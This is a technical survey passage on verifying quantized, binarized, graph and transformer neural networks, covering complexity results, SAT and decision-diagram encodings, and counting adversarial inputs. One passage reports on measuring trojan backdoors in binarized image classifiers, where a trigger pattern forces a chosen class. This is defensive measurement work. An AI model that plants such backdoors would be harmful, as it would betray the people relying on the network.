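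That theorem is about exact linear programs, and rounding can create counterexamples that don't exist in exact arithmetic. For example, a network that halves its input and rounds down to f fractional bits can output 0 for a positive input. Without rounding this is impossible, because half of a positive number is positive. In fixed-point arithmetic, the smallest positive number is 2⁻ᶠ, and half of it rounds down to 0. Every larger input gives an output of at least 2⁻ᶠ, so 2⁻ᶠ is the only positive input with an output of 0.

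With three fractional bits, the solution is 0.001 in binary. With a million fractional bits, the solution has 999,999 zeros after the point, followed by a 1, but the problem description specifies that width in about 20 binary digits. The theorem can't supply this solution because the corresponding linear program has no solution. The published argument for membership in NP therefore has a gap.

The example does not disprove the result, because 2⁻ᶠ can be described briefly without writing out its digits, and every solvable problem of this kind might have a solution with a similarly short description. A proof would have to show that such descriptions always exist and that a program can run the network on them in polynomial time. Without one, the problem is known only to be NP-hard and in NEXPTIME. For fixed-point arithmetic, the automaton argument would lower the upper bound to PSPACE, because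 an additional output neuron can test a linear inequality.

### Why 8-bit networks are still slow to verify

For networks whose weights are already stored in 8 bits, verification is still NP-complete with either kind of property. Henzinger and colleagues present PSPACE-hardness as a reason why tools for quantized networks handle smaller networks than tools for real-valued ones. However, an 8-bit word can hold the truth tables of only three "for every" variables, and a 32-bit word only five. Expanding a formula with three such variables into eight copies, one for each assignment of their values, turns it into an ordinary satisfiability problem. The networks that the tools verify therefore lack the source of the additional hardness.

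Henzinger and colleagues also note that the properties verified in practice are usually combinations of linear inequalities, and that the formulas they use can express more than these. Local robustness is one such combination, and a verifier can split it into linear problems by checking one rival class at a time.

Rounding better explains why the tools are slow, because it removes the advantage of fixing an activation pattern. In a real-valued network, fixing the pattern leaves a linear program, which is easy to solve. In a quantized network, fixing which neurons are clipped still leaves a rounding step in every other neuron, so the remaining problem is an integer program. Integer programming is NP-complete, so each pattern can require another exponential search. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a quantized neuron's activation function is a staircase whose number of steps grows exponentially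 with the bit width, which makes methods based on linear programming very inefficient.

Alsmann and colleagues go too far in concluding that exact tools for quantized networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with real-valued solvers. Two NP-complete problems can be translated into each other in polynomial time, but the translation can make a problem much larger, as with the 18 million clauses for one layer of an 8-bit MNIST classifier. Complexity classes also describe only the worst case, so they are no help in explaining why QVIP was so much faster than a bit-vector tool on the same networks. Counting all the inputs that violate a property is generally harder, and a later section covers it.

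### Graph networks

An 8-bit image classifier has a fixed number of inputs, which keeps its counterexamples short, but a graph neural network accepts graphs of any size, such as molecules or social networks. Each vertex starts with a list of numbers. Each layer adds up the lists of a vertex's neighbours and combines the sum with the vertex's own list, usually through a small feedforward network.

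In *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) study properties that put linear conditions on the numbers at one vertex and on the network's output there. One such property is that the network labels as a bot every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute. Verification is PSPACE-complete even when the bit-width is written in unary, where a width of 8 takes eight symbols. The difficulty comes from the size of the graph, not from large bit-widths.

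In a network with L layers, the output at a vertex depends only on vertices at most L steps away. With ten layers and four neighbours to follow from each vertex, a tree-shaped counterexample can have 4¹⁰ (about a million) vertices at its outermost level. A program can explore the tree one branch at a time and reuse the memory, so polynomial space is enough. Sälzer and colleagues describe this method for graphs with a limit on the number of neighbours, and treat larger and unlimited numbers in a supplement. The method works for any activation function that a program can evaluate in polynomial space.

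Many graph networks also have a global readout, which adds up the lists of all vertices in the graph at every layer. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) shows that this makes verification harder. Deciding whether the network accepts some graph with a given property is NEXPTIME-complete. Deciding whether it accepts every graph with the property, or whether every graph it accepts has the property, is coNEXPTIME-complete. The width is again written in unary, numbers that would overflow stay at the limit, and the hardness results already hold for ReLU.

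The hardness proof uses a tiling problem, which is to cover a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ grid whose opposite edges are joined with coloured tiles so that adjacent colours match. Each square of the grid is a vertex in the graph. The readout limits the number of vertices, which requires arithmetic with at least 2n bits. A grid of about a million squares takes only 20 bits, but 8-bit numbers would limit this construction to a grid of roughly 16 × 16. As with feedforward networks, the proof works only if the bit width grows with the problem.

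Chernobrovkin and colleagues assume in their proof of the upper bound that the network sorts the neighbours by value before summing, because the result of a sum capped at a limit depends on the order of addition. They also replace k + k + … + k with a multiple of k, which is valid in some fixed-point arithmetics but not in floating point.

The complexity falls if the graph can have at most N vertices, with N written in unary. Finding an accepted graph with the given property is then NP-complete, and the other two tasks are coNP-complete. But even small graphs are difficult in practice. Chernobrovkin and colleagues translated such networks into C and checked them with ESBMC, and verification was much slower with two vertices than with one.

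### Transformers

A transformer encoder reads a text of any length and produces an output, such as a decision on whether a message is spam. Its attention layers let each position collect information from the others, with weights that depend on how well their contents match. A positional embedding represents each symbol's position as numbers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a given encoder accepts any text. This covers many verification tasks, since a property fails if the encoder accepts some text that violates it.

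| Encoders | Text length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic, expressive positional embedding, hardmax attention | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| The same, with a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the text length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Any encoder that runs in polynomial time | At most n, with n in unary | In NP |
| Any encoder that runs in polynomial time | At most n, with n in binary | In NEXPTIME |
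| Fixed bit width, periodic positional embedding, softmax or hardmax attention | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
| Fixed bit width, arbitrary positional embedding | Unlimited | Decidable and NEXPTIME-hard |

"Undecidable" means that no program can answer the question correctly for every encoder, however much time it has. Hardmax attention gives all the weight to the best-matching positions, while the more common softmax spreads it over all positions. The two problems with limited length are complete for their classes if the encoders allowed include those in the first row.

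The undecidability proof also uses tiles, arranged in a triangle that the text lists row by row. The positional embedding is enough to calculate each tile's row and column. Attention heads then compare every tile with its neighbours, so the encoder accepts exactly the texts that describe a valid tiling. No program can decide in general whether a valid tiling exists. The numbers in this calculation grow only polynomially with the length of the text, so they fit in a logarithmic number of bits.

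With a fixed number of bits, the encoder can distinguish only a limited number of situations. A sufficiently long text therefore contains a passage that can be removed without changing the output, provided the passage's length is a multiple of the embedding's period. So if an encoder accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length, which a program can guess and check. This makes the problem decidable for quantized encoders, although it is undecidable in exact arithmetic.

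Sälzer and colleagues have no matching lower bound for periodic embeddings. In their tiling proof, the encoder must reject texts that are too long. This seems to require an exponentially long period, and the period counts towards the encoder's size. The proof for arbitrary embeddings avoids this problem. It assumes that overflowing values stop at the largest representable number. The undecidability and hardness proofs all use hardmax, and it is an open question whether similar results hold for softmax.

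A deployed encoder usually has a maximum text length. If that length counts in full towards the size of the problem, the question is in NP, because an accepted text is a short certificate. Even so, with a limit of 512 symbols and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 10²²⁹² candidate texts of the maximum length.

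## How are networks with one-bit weights verified?

A binarized network stores each weight and hidden activation as a single bit representing +1 or −1. A neuron's arithmetic is then just counting, so an ordinary SAT solver can analyze the network.

Multiplying an input by a weight gives 1 if the two have the same sign and −1 if they don't. If a of a neuron's n inputs agree with their weights, the weighted sum is a − (n − a), or 2a − n. The neuron adds its bias b and outputs 1 if the result is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. It therefore outputs 1 exactly when a is at least (n − b)/2. With five inputs and a bias of −1, this threshold is 3. For example:

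| Input number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Input | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Same sign? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agreements so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Three inputs agree, so the weighted sum is 1. Adding the bias gives 0, and the neuron outputs 1.

Any bias from −1 up to, but not including, 1 gives the same threshold. Real-valued constants, including those of batch normalization, therefore disappear from the problem with no loss of exactness. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a neuron with weights 1 and −1, a bias of −0.5 and four batch normalization constants. With these values, the neuron outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ is at least about −1.27. Since this difference can only be −2, 0 or 2, the condition holds when at least one input agrees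 with its weight. Small errors in the constants would matter only if they moved the bound past one of these three values.

If batch normalization multiplies by a negative number, the neuron outputs 1 when the sum is at most the bound. The published rule for this case changes the direction of rounding but keeps "at least", which is probably an oversight. As written, the rule would describe a different network.

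### From counting to clauses

A cardinality constraint requires at least t of n literals to be true, where a literal is a Boolean variable or its negation. An input with a weight of 1 contributes its variable, and one with a weight of −1 contributes the negation, so each literal is true when the input agrees with its weight. If v stands for the output, the example neuron becomes

v ⇔ (x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + ¬x₅ ≥ 3).

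One way to turn this into clauses is to go through every set of three literals. Ten clauses make v true if all three literals in a set are true, and ten more make v false if all three are false. But with this method, a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would need about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses.

Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter instead. It has a variable r(i, j) that is true when at least j of the first i literals are true:

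r(i, j) ⇔ r(i − 1, j) or (lᵢ and r(i − 1, j − 1)).

In the example, r(4, 3) is true because the fourth literal is true and at least two of the first three are. The output v equals r(5, 3). Each of these rules takes at most four clauses, so the neuron with 100 inputs needs about 5,000 extra variables and 20,000 clauses.

The last layer also reduces to cardinality constraints. When the scores of two classes are compared, inputs with the same weight for both classes cancel out, and the others all count equally. A formula can also encode two binarized networks and require that their predictions differ on the same input. If no input satisfies the formula, the networks always predict the same class. Narodytska and colleagues suggest using this to check compressed or altered networks, but their experiments cover only robustness.

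Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues independently developed a SAT encoding and made it smaller by factoring, which means computing any part shared by several neurons only once. Binarized networks offer many opportunities for this because two weights on the same input are either equal or opposite. Suppose two neurons have equal weights on 60 inputs and opposite weights on 40. If p of the 60 and q of the 40 agree with the first neuron's weights, the first neuron has p + q agreements and the second has p + 40 − q, so both totals can be computed from the same two counts.

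### Results of the first encoding

Narodytska and colleagues tested networks with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons, which first convert each greyscale pixel to one bit. Accuracy was 95.7% on MNIST and 70% on a version with photographs behind the digits. The average SAT formula had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. They solved the formula directly, solved an integer program for the same network, and tried a split search.

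The split search divides the network after its first block of layers. One part of the program finds a permitted image and the bits that the first block produces for it. Another checks whether these bits can lead to a wrong class. If they can't, it identifies a subset of the bits that is enough to rule out a wrong class, and excludes every image that produces this subset. These are the instances solved within 300 seconds, out of 200:

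| Images | Attack radius | SAT | Integer program | Split search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 | 130 | 171 |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 | 165 | 188 |
| With photographs | 1 | 191 | 143 | 191 |
| With photographs | 5 | 104 | 70 | 116 |

Integer programming, run with the SCIP solver, did worst in this experiment. QVIP's integer programs were much faster than bit-vector formulas for networks with more bits, but QVIP uses a different solver, Gurobi. In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) propose an integer program that uses the network's structure. They report shorter running times than verifiers for full-precision networks, but that comparison doesn't show whether integer programming or SAT is better for one-bit networks.

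### A solver that counts directly

Sequential counters add thousands of variables that have no meaning in the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, avoid them with MiniSatCS, a SAT solver that stores cardinality constraints directly and keeps track of how many literals are true or false. For the five-input neuron, it can draw these conclusions:

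| Known | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Three literals are true | The output is 1 |
| Three literals are false | The output is −1 |
| The output is 1 and two literals are false | The other literals are true |
| The output is −1 and two literals are true | The other literals are false |

This made verification more than a hundred times faster than with an unmodified SAT solver. Changes to training had an even larger effect. A weight of zero removes an input from the count, so networks with many zeros are easier to verify. The usual method sets every weight below some threshold to zero, but this produces few zeros in the convolutional layers. These layers apply the same weights at many positions in the image, so each nonzero weight appears in many constraints.

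Jia and Rinard instead train a separate on-off mask for the weights, which spreads the zeros more evenly. They compared the two methods on a small convolutional network for MNIST, using 40 test images to measure the solving time:

| | Threshold | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros in the whole network | 81% | 84% |
| Zeros in each layer | 16%, 40%, 84%, 36% | 91%, 90%, 83%, 92% |
| Mean solving time | 756 s | 0.002 s |
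| Accuracy | 97.59% | 97.35% |

On CIFAR-10 the mask also helped, but by a factor of about 90, from 0.267 to 0.003 seconds.

Training can also influence the thresholds. The solver represents a neuron's condition as "at most b literals are true", and when b is small, it can determine the neuron's output after only a few true literals. Jia and Rinard add a penalty for values of b above 5. On a larger convolutional network for MNIST, the strongest penalty reduced the average b from 148 to 2.7 and the mean solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds, while accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. On CIFAR-10, the solving time fell from 206 seconds to 0.009 seconds, but accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.2%.

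### Why one bit is not enough to make verification easy

The larger network already had one-bit weights when verifying it took 2,443 seconds per image, so most of the later speedup in verification came from the training penalty. Jia and Rinard note that earlier verifiers for binarized networks scaled worse than those for real-valued ones.

Verifying binarized networks remains NP-hard if zero weights are allowed, because two layers can then represent any 3SAT formula. A neuron with a threshold of 1 computes "or", and one whose threshold equals its number of inputs computes "and".

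The jump in the activation function also makes bound propagation less useful. If a ReLU neuron's sum lies between −0.1 and 0.1, its output lies between 0 and 0.1. A binarized neuron with the same sum can output either −1 or 1, so the bounds provide no information about its output.

### Speed and accuracy compared with real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard compared their networks with real-valued ones of the same architecture that Xiao and colleagues had trained to be easy to verify. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. The radius refers to pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the one-bit result first and the real-valued result after the slash:

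| Dataset and radius | Network | Mean time | Verified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 0.016 s / 5.5 s | 89.3% / 94.3% | 97.4% / 98.7% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 0.11 s / 157 s | 91.7% / 95.6% | 97.5% / 99.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 0.015 s / 7.1 s | 66.4% / 80.7% | 94.3% / 97.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 0.12 s / 204 s | 77.6% / 59.6% | 96.4% / 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 0.027 s / 66 s | 26.1% / 45.9% | 46.6% / 61.1% |
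| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 0.18 s / 366 s | 30.5% / 41.4% | 47.4% / 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 0.033 s / 61 s | 18.9% / 20.3% | 37.8% / 40.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 0.18 s / 422 s | 22.6% / 19.8% | 35.0% / 42.8% |

The one-bit networks were 338 to 2,441 times faster to verify than the real-valued ones. The real-valued times come from the earlier publication, so the ratios also reflect differences in hardware and software, but these are unlikely to explain factors this large. Based on its layer sizes, the large network has about 48,000 neurons on MNIST, far more than any network tested with EQV.

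The one-bit networks had lower verified accuracy than the real-valued networks in six of the eight comparisons, by as much as 20 points, so Jia and Rinard's description of the results as comparable in most cases is generous. In the two comparisons where the one-bit networks did better, the verifier for the real-valued networks ran out of time on 24.1% and 5.4% of the images. If the real-valued networks are robust on those images, their verified accuracy would be 83.7% and 25.2%, higher than that of the one-bit networks.

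Coarse input rounding also helps the one-bit networks. Jia and Rinard propose rounding each pixel to a multiple of 2ε when training against a radius of ε. At a radius of 0.3, an attacker can change a brightness of 0.5 to anything from 0.2 to 0.8, but the network receives only 0 or 0.6. With ordinary 8-bit pixels, the same range would contain about 150 values. The proofs are valid because the rounding is part of the network, but that network discards most of the brightness information.

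The exact results also show that gradient attacks can overstate the robustness of one-bit networks. With a common gradient approximation, a large CIFAR-10 network classified 22.8% of test images correctly under attack, but its verified accuracy was only 11.1%. Better gradients, together with counterexamples from the solver during training, raised verified accuracy to 22.6% and accuracy under attack to 26.4%.

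### Networks that are only partly binarized

SAT encodings of this kind require every hidden activation to be a single bit, but some designs binarize only certain layers. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extends the real-valued verifier Marabou to handle these mixed networks. For each binarized neuron, Marabou can split the search into one case where the sum is at least 0 and the output is 1, and another where the sum is negative and the output is −1.

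It also uses linear bounds to avoid splitting. In one example, an input x lies between −1 and 1, and the output is sign(3x + 1) + sign(−4x + 2). Separate intervals for the two terms only show that the output is at least −2. Linear constraints that connect both terms to x raise this bound to −8/9. The output can only be −2, 0 or 2, so it must be at least 0.

Marabou encodes a negative sum as one that is at most −ε. Like the ε in EQV's rounding constraints, this could exclude a counterexample, because sums can come arbitrarily close to 0 in a layer that takes real-valued pixels as input. The method is therefore not bit-precise, though it covers more kinds of network than the SAT encodings.

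Amir and colleagues solved 458 of 500 queries about an MNIST network with 90% accuracy. Half of the queries had a radius of 1 or more on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so they let every pixel take any value and do not test robustness. A more informative test used XNOR-Net, a partly binarized design, on Fashion-MNIST with radii up to 0.3. In 300 queries, the verifier Marabou proved robustness 138 times, found 65 counterexamples and ran out of time on the other 97. Proofs took 9 seconds on average and counterexamples 22 minutes. The network was only 71% accurate, and Amir and colleagues did not compare Marabou with SAT-based tools.

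### Proofs that a separate program can check

MiniSatCS can report that no counterexample exists, but it gives no proof that another program could check. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that also stores cardinality constraints directly but records each inference it makes from them. For example, if x₄ is true exactly when at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true, and x₄ is false, then x₁ and x₃ can't both be true. The proof contains this inference as a single step. A checker that has been formally verified down to its machine code then confirms the step.

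The researchers used 960 robustness problems, of which 125 had no counterexample. Their solver solved all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs. When they translated the same problems into clauses, the SAT solver CaDiCaL and its checker completed only 77. Their solver was also about twice as fast as MiniSatCS. While developing the proof system, the researchers found a bug in their solver that caused wrong inferences and would probably have been missed by ordinary testing.

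The other 835 problems had counterexamples. Yang and colleagues argue that we should expect some adversarial inputs in any trained network, so it can be more useful to estimate how many there are. The next section covers such estimates.

### Do ternary language models fit these methods?

Yang and colleagues name binarized language models as a future target. BitNet b1.58, a possible candidate from Microsoft researchers, only partly fits the encoding. Its weights are −1, 0 or 1, which the encoding can handle because a zero removes an input from the count. But its activations are 8-bit integers, so its neurons add and subtract integers instead of just counting agreements.

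Jia and Rinard encode a many-valued pixel as a row of Boolean variables, with the number of true variables giving the pixel's value. An 8-bit activation would need 255 such variables. The constraint for a neuron with 1,000 such inputs would then have up to 255,000 literals, and the neuron's 8-bit output would need up to 255 thresholds instead of one. Storing each activation as eight binary digits takes fewer variables, but the digits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, so the constraint is no longer a simple count of true literals.

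BitNet-style layers are therefore better suited to the bit-vector and integer-programming methods used for multi-bit networks. Ternary weights make the formulas in those methods smaller, because multiplying an input by 1, 0 or −1 takes no additions before the final sum, whereas multiplying it by 45 took three in the earlier bit-vector example. This reduction doesn't apply to attention, which multiplies activations by one another.

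## How can the inputs that violate a property be counted?

A verifier returns the same answer, "not robust", whether a network fails on one input among billions or on a tenth of all inputs. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes two compressed networks that deviate too far from the original, one on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%. A yes-or-no test rejects both, although the first may be good enough for many uses. Conventional verification requires a program to work on all inputs, but *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020), a survey of counting methods, notes that a few counterexamples seem acceptable for neural networks.

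Quantitative verification counts the inputs that satisfy condition A but violate condition B. Dividing this count by the number of inputs that satisfy A gives the share of permitted inputs that violate the property. This share indicates how often random disturbances will cause a failure, but it is less useful against an attacker, who needs only one violating input and can search for it with gradients.

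### Why counting is hard

An NP problem is to decide whether a certificate exists, and the corresponding #P (pronounced "sharp P") problem is to count the certificates. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, including counting the assignments that satisfy a Boolean formula. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, prove that quantitative verification is #P-hard even for binarized networks. They turn any formula made of clauses into a network and a property with exactly as many satisfying inputs as the formula has satisfying assignments.

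#P-hard problems are probably much harder than NP-complete ones. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, a fast method for exact counting would also give fast methods for problems that alternate "for every" and "there is" any fixed number of times.

Estimating the count to within a constant factor is easier than counting exactly, but still NP-hard. Such an estimate is 0 if no input violates the property and positive otherwise, so it also determines whether a violation exists. In practice, approximate counters use a SAT solver to answer such yes-or-no questions and need relatively few calls to it.

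### Halving the violating inputs at random

A parity constraint requires the number of ones in a random subset of the input bits to be odd or even, depending on a coin toss. For example, it may require an odd number of ones among bits 1, 4 and 5. The input 10011 has three ones in those positions and passes, while 10010 has two and fails. Every input has a 50% chance of passing a random constraint. The outcomes for any two inputs are independent, so a constraint removes about half of a large set even if its members are very similar.

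Suppose a network has 20 input bits, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. The counter adds parity constraints until only a few violating inputs remain. The SAT solver finds these one at a time, with a new clause to exclude each input once it is found. If 9 violating inputs remain after 12 constraints, the estimate is 9 × 2¹² = 36,864 violating inputs, or about 3.5% of all inputs.

An estimate based on nine survivors is rough. If the true count is 36,864, the number of survivors has a standard deviation of about 3 from run to run, a third of its average. Practical counters reduce the error by stopping while more inputs remain and taking the median of several runs. For a true count N and an estimate c, they guarantee that

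N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N

with probability at least 1 − δ. The user chooses ε and δ, and the probability refers to the random choice of constraints. Baluta and colleagues use ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. With these settings, an estimate of 36,864 means that the true count lies between 20,480 and 66,355, or 2.0% to 6.3% of inputs, with at least 80% confidence.

### Why the encoding must preserve the count

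Translating a binarized neuron into clauses introduces extra variables, as in the sequential counter of the previous section. If the same violating input satisfies the formula with several assignments to these variables, the formula has more solutions than there are violating inputs. The extra solutions don't affect a yes-or-no verifier, but they would make a count too high.

Baluta and colleagues give the example of the constraint x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2, which only x₁ = x₃ = 1 satisfies. Their encoding uses a small sorting circuit with outputs y₁ and y₂, which stand for "at least one input is true" and "at least two are". The clauses require y₂ to be true but allow y₁ to be either true or false, so the formula has two solutions instead of one.

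The counter counts each setting of the input variables once, regardless of the values of the other variables. The count is correct if every violating input is part of at least one solution and every solution contains a violating input. Baluta and colleagues prove that their encoding meets both conditions, even after they join the formulas for separate neurons. The input format can also inflate the count. A feature with five categories takes three bits, which have eight possible values, so the property must exclude the three unused values.

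### What NPAQ counted

Baluta and colleagues implemented this method in a tool called NPAQ. They tested it on 84 binarized networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters, which gave 1,056 formulas. NPAQ solved 1,025 of them (97.1%) within the limit of 24 hours per formula. Writing a formula took about a minute at most, so counting took almost all of the time. The network with three hidden layers caused 27 of the 31 timeouts.

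The robustness study used MNIST digits reduced to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. For 30 test images, NPAQ estimated the share of altered images that the network misclassifies. These are the averages:

| Hidden layers | Accuracy | Up to 2 pixels flipped | 3 flipped | 4 flipped | 5 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 50 and 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
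| 100 and 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% |
| 200, 100 and 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% |

Baluta and colleagues conclude that the most accurate network has the most adversarial inputs and that the network with one hidden layer has the fewest. The averages support this only when five pixels are flipped, and in that case NPAQ timed out on 17 of the 30 images for the most accurate network. With fewer flips, the network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons had the most adversarial inputs on average, and the one with layers of 100 and 50 had the fewest.

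They also retrained the networks on adversarial examples in two ways. Of the 16 retrained versions, 11 had more adversarial inputs within two flips than the original network. However, the averages differ by less than a factor of two, and the guarantee allows each estimate to be wrong by a factor of 1.8 in either direction. The comparison therefore does not establish which network is more robust.

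Running the network on every altered image would have been simpler and given exact counts. A 100-pixel image has only 5,051 versions with at most two flipped pixels, including the original, and about 75 million with exactly five. A program that handles 64 one-bit weights per operation could run even the largest of these networks on all these versions within minutes.

The second study concerned trojans, which make a network output a chosen class when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. With the trigger fixed, 2⁹⁶ images are possible, too many to test one by one. In one network, the trojan worked on 82% of test images with the trigger but on only 0.8% of all possible images with it. Almost all of these possible images look like random noise, so an attacker who adds the trigger to ordinary pictures would care about the 82% figure. The study also compared versions of each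 network saved at three stages of training to find when the trojan was most effective. The most effective stage was the same by both measures in only 10 of 20 cases.

The third study examined fairness in networks that use census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. NPAQ counted how often the prediction changes when two people differ only in marital status, gender or race. On average, it changed for 19% of all possible combinations of the other features. The direction of the change varied between networks. In one, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income in 9.1% of cases and lowered it in 2.1%. In another, the same change raised it in 5.8% and lowered it in 10.2%.

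The fairness results also provide a check on NPAQ's accuracy, because it estimated the shares of unchanged, higher and lower predictions separately, and these should add up to 100%. The 12 totals lie between 98.4% and 103.1%, so the estimates were probably much more accurate than ε = 0.8 requires. In a test on three of the fairness formulas, reducing ε to 0.1 changed the counts by at most about 10%, and NPAQ took 16 times as long on average.

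### Faster counting and checkable counts

The extra variables make counting slower and more error-prone. Yang and colleagues avoid them with a counter based on their solver for cardinality constraints. On the 960 robustness problems from the NPAQ benchmark, their counter completed 868 counts. The same counting algorithm completed 770 when it worked with clauses, and the exact counter Ganak completed 424.

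The counter can also produce a certificate, which lists the inputs that satisfy the parity constraints and proves that there are no others. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, it produced 832 counts with certificates, and a separate checker confirmed 827 of them. The earlier clause-based version had only 41 confirmed counts, largely because its certificates must record the value of every extra variable. A certificate cannot prove that the parity constraints were chosen at random, so the guarantee still depends on the random number generator.

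### Exact counting with decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram represents a Boolean function as a graph. Each node tests one input bit and has one arrow for 0 and another for 1, and every path ends at "true" or "false". Paths lead to the same node if the result depends on the remaining bits in the same way, which can make the graph much smaller than a full truth table.

Suppose a binarized neuron outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs agree with their weights. The diagram needs four nodes, and a program can count the inputs by working backwards from the end:

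| Inputs read | Agreements so far | Settings of the remaining inputs that give output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 of 8 |

Each number is the sum of the numbers at the ends of its two arrows. In the second row, another agreement decides the output and leaves the third input free, which gives two settings. A disagreement leads to the first row, which adds one more setting. This method works for any diagram and takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

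The difficult part is building the diagram. A single neuron with n inputs and a threshold of k needs at most k(n − k + 1) nodes, or 2,550 for 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, but a whole network can need vastly more. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), from the group that later developed QVIP, builds one diagram per neuron and combines them layer by layer. At each new layer, it considers only the values that the previous layer can produce. It produces a separate diagram for each class, so it can also count how many images the network mistakes for each wrong class.

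An earlier method by Shih, Darwiche and Choi learns the diagram from two kinds of query. The first runs the network on a single input. The second uses a SAT solver to check whether the current diagram agrees with the network on every permitted input, and any disagreement is used to correct the diagram. Learning a diagram with 1,000 nodes takes 1,000 SAT checks and more than six million runs of the network. According to Zhang and colleagues, this method took 403 seconds on a network with 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons, while BDD4BNN took about 3 seconds on a network with 10 hidden neurons. Both tests covered inputs with up to six flipped bits.

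Counting over all possible inputs remains difficult. BDD4BNN took about three hours and 153 million BDD nodes for a network with 36 inputs and 25 hidden neurons. With 64 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, it ran out of time after eight hours.

BDD4BNN does better when the count is limited to inputs close to a given image. For a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 30, 50, 50 and 50 neurons, about 3 × 10¹⁴ images are within six bit flips of a given image, and BDD4BNN counted the adversarial ones exactly in four minutes on average. The average rose to about three hours when the first layer had 50 neurons instead of 30.

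Zhang and colleagues report that BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ. The speedup shrinks as the region grows. For a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, it fell from 416 times at two flips to 40 times at three and 5 times at four.

They also used their exact counts to check NPAQ's guarantee. Of 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count, slightly below the guaranteed 80%. Chance could explain the shortfall, but 26 misses are surprising because the fairness totals suggest that NPAQ is usually much more accurate than its guarantee requires. Errors in the exact counts may explain some of the misses. For one network, these counts imply that on average 97% of images within four flips are adversarial. But another table in the same paper gives a share of at most 3% for four of the ten test images, which would make that average impossible.

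### Networks with more than one bit

QVIP and the other multi-bit tools in earlier sections give only yes-or-no answers. Downing and colleagues address counting for multi-bit networks in *Quantitative symbolic robustness verification for quantized neural networks*.

Parity-based counting works in principle for any bit width. Bit-blasting turns a quantized network into clauses, and if these describe every logic gate completely, each input determines the values of all the extra variables, so no input is counted more than once. The main obstacle is the number of clauses. The first layer of the 8-bit MNIST classifier discussed earlier takes about 18 million before simplification, roughly three times as many as NPAQ's largest formulas contain.

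Decision diagrams have a worse problem with 8-bit neurons. A diagram for a binarized neuron with 100 inputs must distinguish at most 101 possible numbers of agreements between inputs and weights, whereas an 8-bit neuron with as many inputs can have millions of different partial sums.

### When random sampling is enough

A much simpler way to estimate the share of violating inputs is to run the network on random inputs and count the failures. In the example with 36,864 violating inputs, 10,000 random inputs would produce about 350 failures, and the estimate would be within 0.4 percentage points of the true 3.5% with 95% confidence. Sampling is therefore far more precise here than parity-based counting, which gives a range of 2.0% to 6.3%, and it takes less than a second for a small network. It also works at any bit width and needs no encoding, so it can test the deployed program directly.

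The accuracy of sampling depends on the number of samples and the share of inputs that violate the property, not on how many inputs are possible. Sampling could therefore have answered most of the questions in the NPAQ studies. For the fairness networks, where 19% of predictions changed, a few thousand samples would have been enough. The smallest share in the trojan study was 0.15%, which 100,000 samples would estimate to within about a sixth of its value.

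Sampling fails when violations are very rare. If one input in a trillion violates the property, a trillion samples will contain only one violation on average. If n samples contain no violation, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the share of violating inputs is below about 3/n. At a million runs per second, it would take five weeks to show that this share is below one in a trillion.

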